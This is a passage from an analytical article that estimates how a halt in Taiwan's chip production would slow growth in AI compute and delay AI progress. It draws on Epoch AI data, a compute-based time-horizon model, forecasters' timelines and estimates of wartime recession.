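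If Taiwan's factories survive, the speed of the restart can matter more than the length of the halt. Suppose production stops completely for a year. If it resumes at its old level and then grows 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power stays 12 months behind where it would have been without the halt. If production instead returns immediately to the level it would have reached without the halt, the lag shrinks to less than four months within a year of the restart, because at 2.5-fold growth each year's new chips have more computing power than all earlier chips combined.

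A full return to trend would be difficult because TSMC would have to install a year's worth of extra machines at once, after a year in which it might have been unable to build anything. But ASML could keep making machines during the halt, and designers abroad could keep improving their chips. The result would probably fall between the two cases. After the halt ended, the first new chips could take up to four months to arrive.

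Like Epoch's sales data, the formula ignores chips that wear out. This is safe when the stock is growing quickly, because older generations of Nvidia chips tend to account for less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction, according to Epoch AI. But in a long outage, nobody could replace failed chips. If 5% of the stock failed each year and no production survived, the lag after three years would be 38 months instead of 36. Owners would have good reason to keep their old chips running, since they couldn't buy better ones.

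A larger uncertainty is whether computing power would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year without an outage. Epoch AI argued, using figures up to mid-2025, that growth was likely to slow. Investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before spending more. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger expansions need new data centres, then power plants and eventually new fabs. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On this argument, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030, as the trend implies.

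If the stock would otherwise have only doubled each year, each month of lag would represent less lost computing power. A complete halt would leave the stock at an eighth of its trend level after three years, compared with about a sixteenth at the faster rate. With 10% of additions surviving, the lag after three years would be slightly longer, at 27 months instead of 24, because the surviving factories would add less.

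The slowdown Epoch predicted hasn't clearly appeared in its data yet. But TSMC's shortage of clean rooms is the kind of delay Epoch had in mind, so a trend of 2.5-fold growth through 2029 is probably at the high end.

### Training on a stock that has stopped growing

A single lab could still train larger models for a while, even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI expects that labs facing slower growth could increase their training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. A complete halt would allow less growth, because the lab's own stock would stop growing too. If a lab raised the share of its chips used for its largest training run from a quarter to three quarters, the run could be three times as large, which equals about eight months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate.

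The lab could also try to get chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was still only about a tenth of the world's stock. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of these companies rent chips to labs. A lab that raised its share of the world's stock from 10% to 30%, and also used three quarters of its chips for one run, could make that run nine times as large. This would keep training compute on its fivefold trend for about 16 months.

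Both steps would leave the lab with fewer chips for experiments and for serving users. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is already growing much faster than supply. Turning away paying customers would also make it harder for the lab to outbid other companies for chips. Only a few labs could do this at once, because if three of them each took 30% of the world's stock, everyone else would have to share the remaining 10%.

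## How lost computing power turns into delay

If the world's stock of AI chips falls 12 months behind its trend, AI progress may be delayed by less than 12 months, because developers also improve their software. Better training methods, for example, get more out of the same chips. The length of the delay depends on how much of this software progress could continue without new chips.

### Early estimates

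In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of reaching transformative AGI (AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less) by 2043. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. They gave a 70% chance to one of these, that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would derail progress. They argued that even if an invasion didn't start a wider war, the sanctions that followed would shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

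The risk of war contributed little to the low forecast in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". Leaving it out would raise the estimated probability only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. But the paper predicted that losing TSMC would delay AI by years, and a reader objected that Samsung seemed to be only about one generation of chip technology behind TSMC, and Intel about two. Nvidia had also used Samsung for its leading GPUs not long before.

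The two authors replied that switching manufacturers would take a handful of years, and listed the steps. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to determine which existing contracts it could end. Engineers at both companies would then adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process, make new masks, start production and fix the early manufacturing problems. After that, the industry would still have to build new fabs, because Apple and TSMC's other customers would also need capacity.

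Bidding is probably easier now than in 2023, when the authors doubted that Nvidia would outbid Apple. The other steps still apply. Both sides of the exchange also discussed only the logic die. A rival one generation behind TSMC in logic may still have very little of the packaging capacity that AI chips need, so the reader's objection is weaker than it seems.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most AI forecasters assume a war over Taiwan would be fought over AI, but that China might well act sooner for other reasons. At the time, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% might be a bit high, but still wanted forecasters to state whether their timelines allowed for a war.

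The post cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up to TSMC. It links to the source only as "this report" and doesn't explain whether catching up means matching TSMC's technology or replacing its output. The estimate is more believable for technology than for output, because by Epoch AI's estimates, 20 months is almost long enough to upgrade an existing factory but far too short to build a new one. The post also cites a much gloomier view, that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

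### A model that ties progress to compute

These estimates are about how long chip production would take to recover. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities.

They measure those abilities by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

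The model has two equations. The first is:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is software efficiency, so A × C measures how much training the developer effectively gets. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how quickly software efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and λ sets how much it helps to run extra experiments. β is positive, so each percentage gain in efficiency takes more work than the one before.

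If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Software progress then depends on compute, as training does. If a lab's compute grows half as fast, its software efficiency and time horizon eventually grow half as fast too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so A stays fixed while C changes. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope in both families.

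Across 30 data points, a single slope relating training compute to time horizon, both on logarithmic scales, explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level. Correcting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gave a time horizon nearly three times as long.

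The evidence is limited. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and their direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models. More importantly for an outage, the test holds software fixed, so it can't show whether software would keep improving if developers had no new chips for experiments.

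Whitfill and colleagues illustrated the possible effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the milestone comes seven years later than under a simple extrapolation of the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

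A lasting loss of Taiwan's factories would resemble this scenario, since growth would stay low for years. If growth returned to its old rate after a one-year halt, however, every later level of compute would arrive a year late, and every milestone in the model would eventually be delayed by about a year, regardless of difficulty.

### What happens when compute stops growing

If the stock of chips stopped growing, software would keep improving, but more and more slowly. In the model's second equation, dA/dt stays above zero as long as developers have any chips for experiments. Read literally, the model's main result implies that time horizons stop growing as soon as compute does, but that result describes growth after software progress has had time to adjust.

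The size of this effect depends on λ and β. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI when they add human researchers to the model. If β is 1, an assumption made only for illustration, and compute was growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt, software efficiency would rise 2.4-fold in a normal year and still 1.9-fold in a year without new chips.

At the end of that year, AI would be about eight months behind where it would have been without the outage. A year after the restart, the gap would be about 10 months, and it would later approach 12. It would keep growing because software builds on earlier experiments, and developers would have run fewer of them.

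Extra researchers could make up for a little of the missing compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if that growth continued, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth entirely would reduce it by about 90%, so a one-year halt would delay progress in time horizons by about 11 months.

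### Two estimates for a one-year halt

In this scenario, Taiwan-dependent chip production stops completely for a year, and growth then resumes at its old rate from the lower level. If progress depends entirely on compute, the delay is 12 months, the same as the compute lag.

Now assume instead that software efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate during the halt. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the time horizon data that this rate is about 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute normally grows 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75-fold a year, and the halt removes one year of the 2.5-fold part:

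delay = ln 2.5 / ln 8.75 ≈ 0.42 years, or about 5 months

If software progress is threefold a year, the delay is about 5.5 months. The rate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, which gives delays of roughly seven months at the slowest rate and two and a half months at the fastest.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. This figure does not narrow this range because it measures prices, which newer chips and price competition can lower without any improvement in training methods. Putting it into the formula would therefore understate the delay.

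The ratio of 0.42 also applies to longer outages. Losing Taiwan's factories for three years could realistically put compute 31 months behind. AI would then be about 13 months behind if software kept improving 3.5-fold a year, and up to 31 months behind if progress depended entirely on compute.

A one-year halt would probably cause a delay of more than five months. Developers achieved the 3.5-fold rate while their computing power was growing quickly, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a freeze on new chips would very likely affect. But labs could protect their experiments for a while by serving fewer users, which is a reason to expect a delay of less than the full 12 months.

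The delay could be shorter than five months if AI systems become good enough to improve their own software. Better software would make the systems better researchers, who would then improve the software further, so progress could speed up even on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues rule it out by assuming that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits software progress. They note that their model would no longer be accurate once this process began.

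### Why the date of the outage matters

Forecasters disagree about how close AI is to doing its own research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026). Full automation requires more than replacing AI researchers, so the 13-year gap overstates the disagreement.

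If the AI Futures Project is right, a complete halt in Taiwanese production at the start of 2027 might come too late to make much difference. Chips already on their way to data centres would keep the computing power in use growing until between May and September, so by the end of the year it would have been flat for only four to eight months. A milestone due then would be delayed by about two to three months if software kept improving at its usual rate, and by four to eight months if progress depended on compute.

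A halt in 2029 would come after that milestone and would instead limit how many AI researchers could run at once, although that number might already be very large. Stewart also reports an estimate by Epoch's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Whether AI could keep improving quickly with that workforce and no new chips is the same question as whether a software-only singularity is possible.

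Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade after a one-year halt in either 2027 or 2029. Simply adding the delay moves that date to late 2040 or 2041, but this assumes that compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year until then. Thirteen years of such growth would multiply the stock about 150,000 times, which isn't plausible, so growth will have to slow at some point.

The effect of that slowdown on the delay depends on why growth slows. If demand or electricity limits growth in the 2030s, chipmakers would have years to catch up, and a halt in 2027 might have almost no effect on 2040. A halt in 2029 would leave them slightly less time. But if chip production is still the limit, the lost output could cause a longer delay than it would now, because slower growth takes longer to make up the same shortfall.

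Even a forecaster with a late median may give some chance to an early date. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI progress, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that 20% were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, a delay of 5 to 12 months would push 4 to 10 percentage points of it past the start of 2029. The critic of the 2023 paper similarly accepted that a delay of a couple of years matters a great deal to a forecast for 2043 if most of the probability lies just before that date.

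The LessWrong post predates the AI Futures Project's November update and partly relies on longer timelines. Its author concedes that readers who confidently expect superintelligence to be well on its way before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The update therefore weakens the case that a war would come first, but it doesn't make a war less likely.

### Recession and lost investment

The calculations so far assume that the rest of the economy carries on as before, which a war over Taiwan would make very unlikely. Bloomberg Economics estimates that in the first year a war would reduce output by 6.6% in the US, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea, the main source of HBM. A year-long blockade without a war would reduce world output by 5.3% and US output by 3.2%.

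Bloomberg's model combines the effects of chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. Bloomberg warns that the damage to the US could be greater than the model shows, because US share prices and investment depend so heavily on optimism about AI. In a 2022 report cited by TechSpot, the Semiconductor Industry Association gave a higher estimate, forecasting that US output would fall by 11% if Taiwanese chips were cut off.

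A recession would do little to reduce chip purchases while there were no new chips to buy. The damage would come later, when TSMC needed money to rebuild and its customers had to commit to new orders. If weak investment limited computing power to doubling each year for two years after a one-year halt, the compute lag would rise from 12 months to about 18, and AI would be delayed by 7 to 18 months. In their exchange with the critic, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that companies might hold off on new fabs because they couldn't tell whether a conflict would escalate or end.

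Governments could shorten the delay by paying for fabs themselves, especially if they came to see AI as a military priority. But treating AI as a military priority might also make data centres targets. According to the LessWrong post, sabotage between the US and China could delay advanced AI significantly. The formulas above don't cover the loss of existing chips.

Daniel Carey's October 2026 report for Epoch covers this wider economic damage. Carey finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US, measured by the share of each country's spending that ends up with chipmakers, including through purchases of phones, cars and other goods that contain chips. In 2022 that share was $15.20 of every $1,000 in China and $5.70 in the US. He also simulates how different shocks would affect prices.

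This ratio measures the exposure of whole economies, not of AI development. China could suffer more from a chip shortage because it buys more electronics and machinery, even if its AI labs lost no more computing power than American ones. The labs' exposure depends on where they get their AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and a halt in Taiwan would cut off most of the smugglers' supply.
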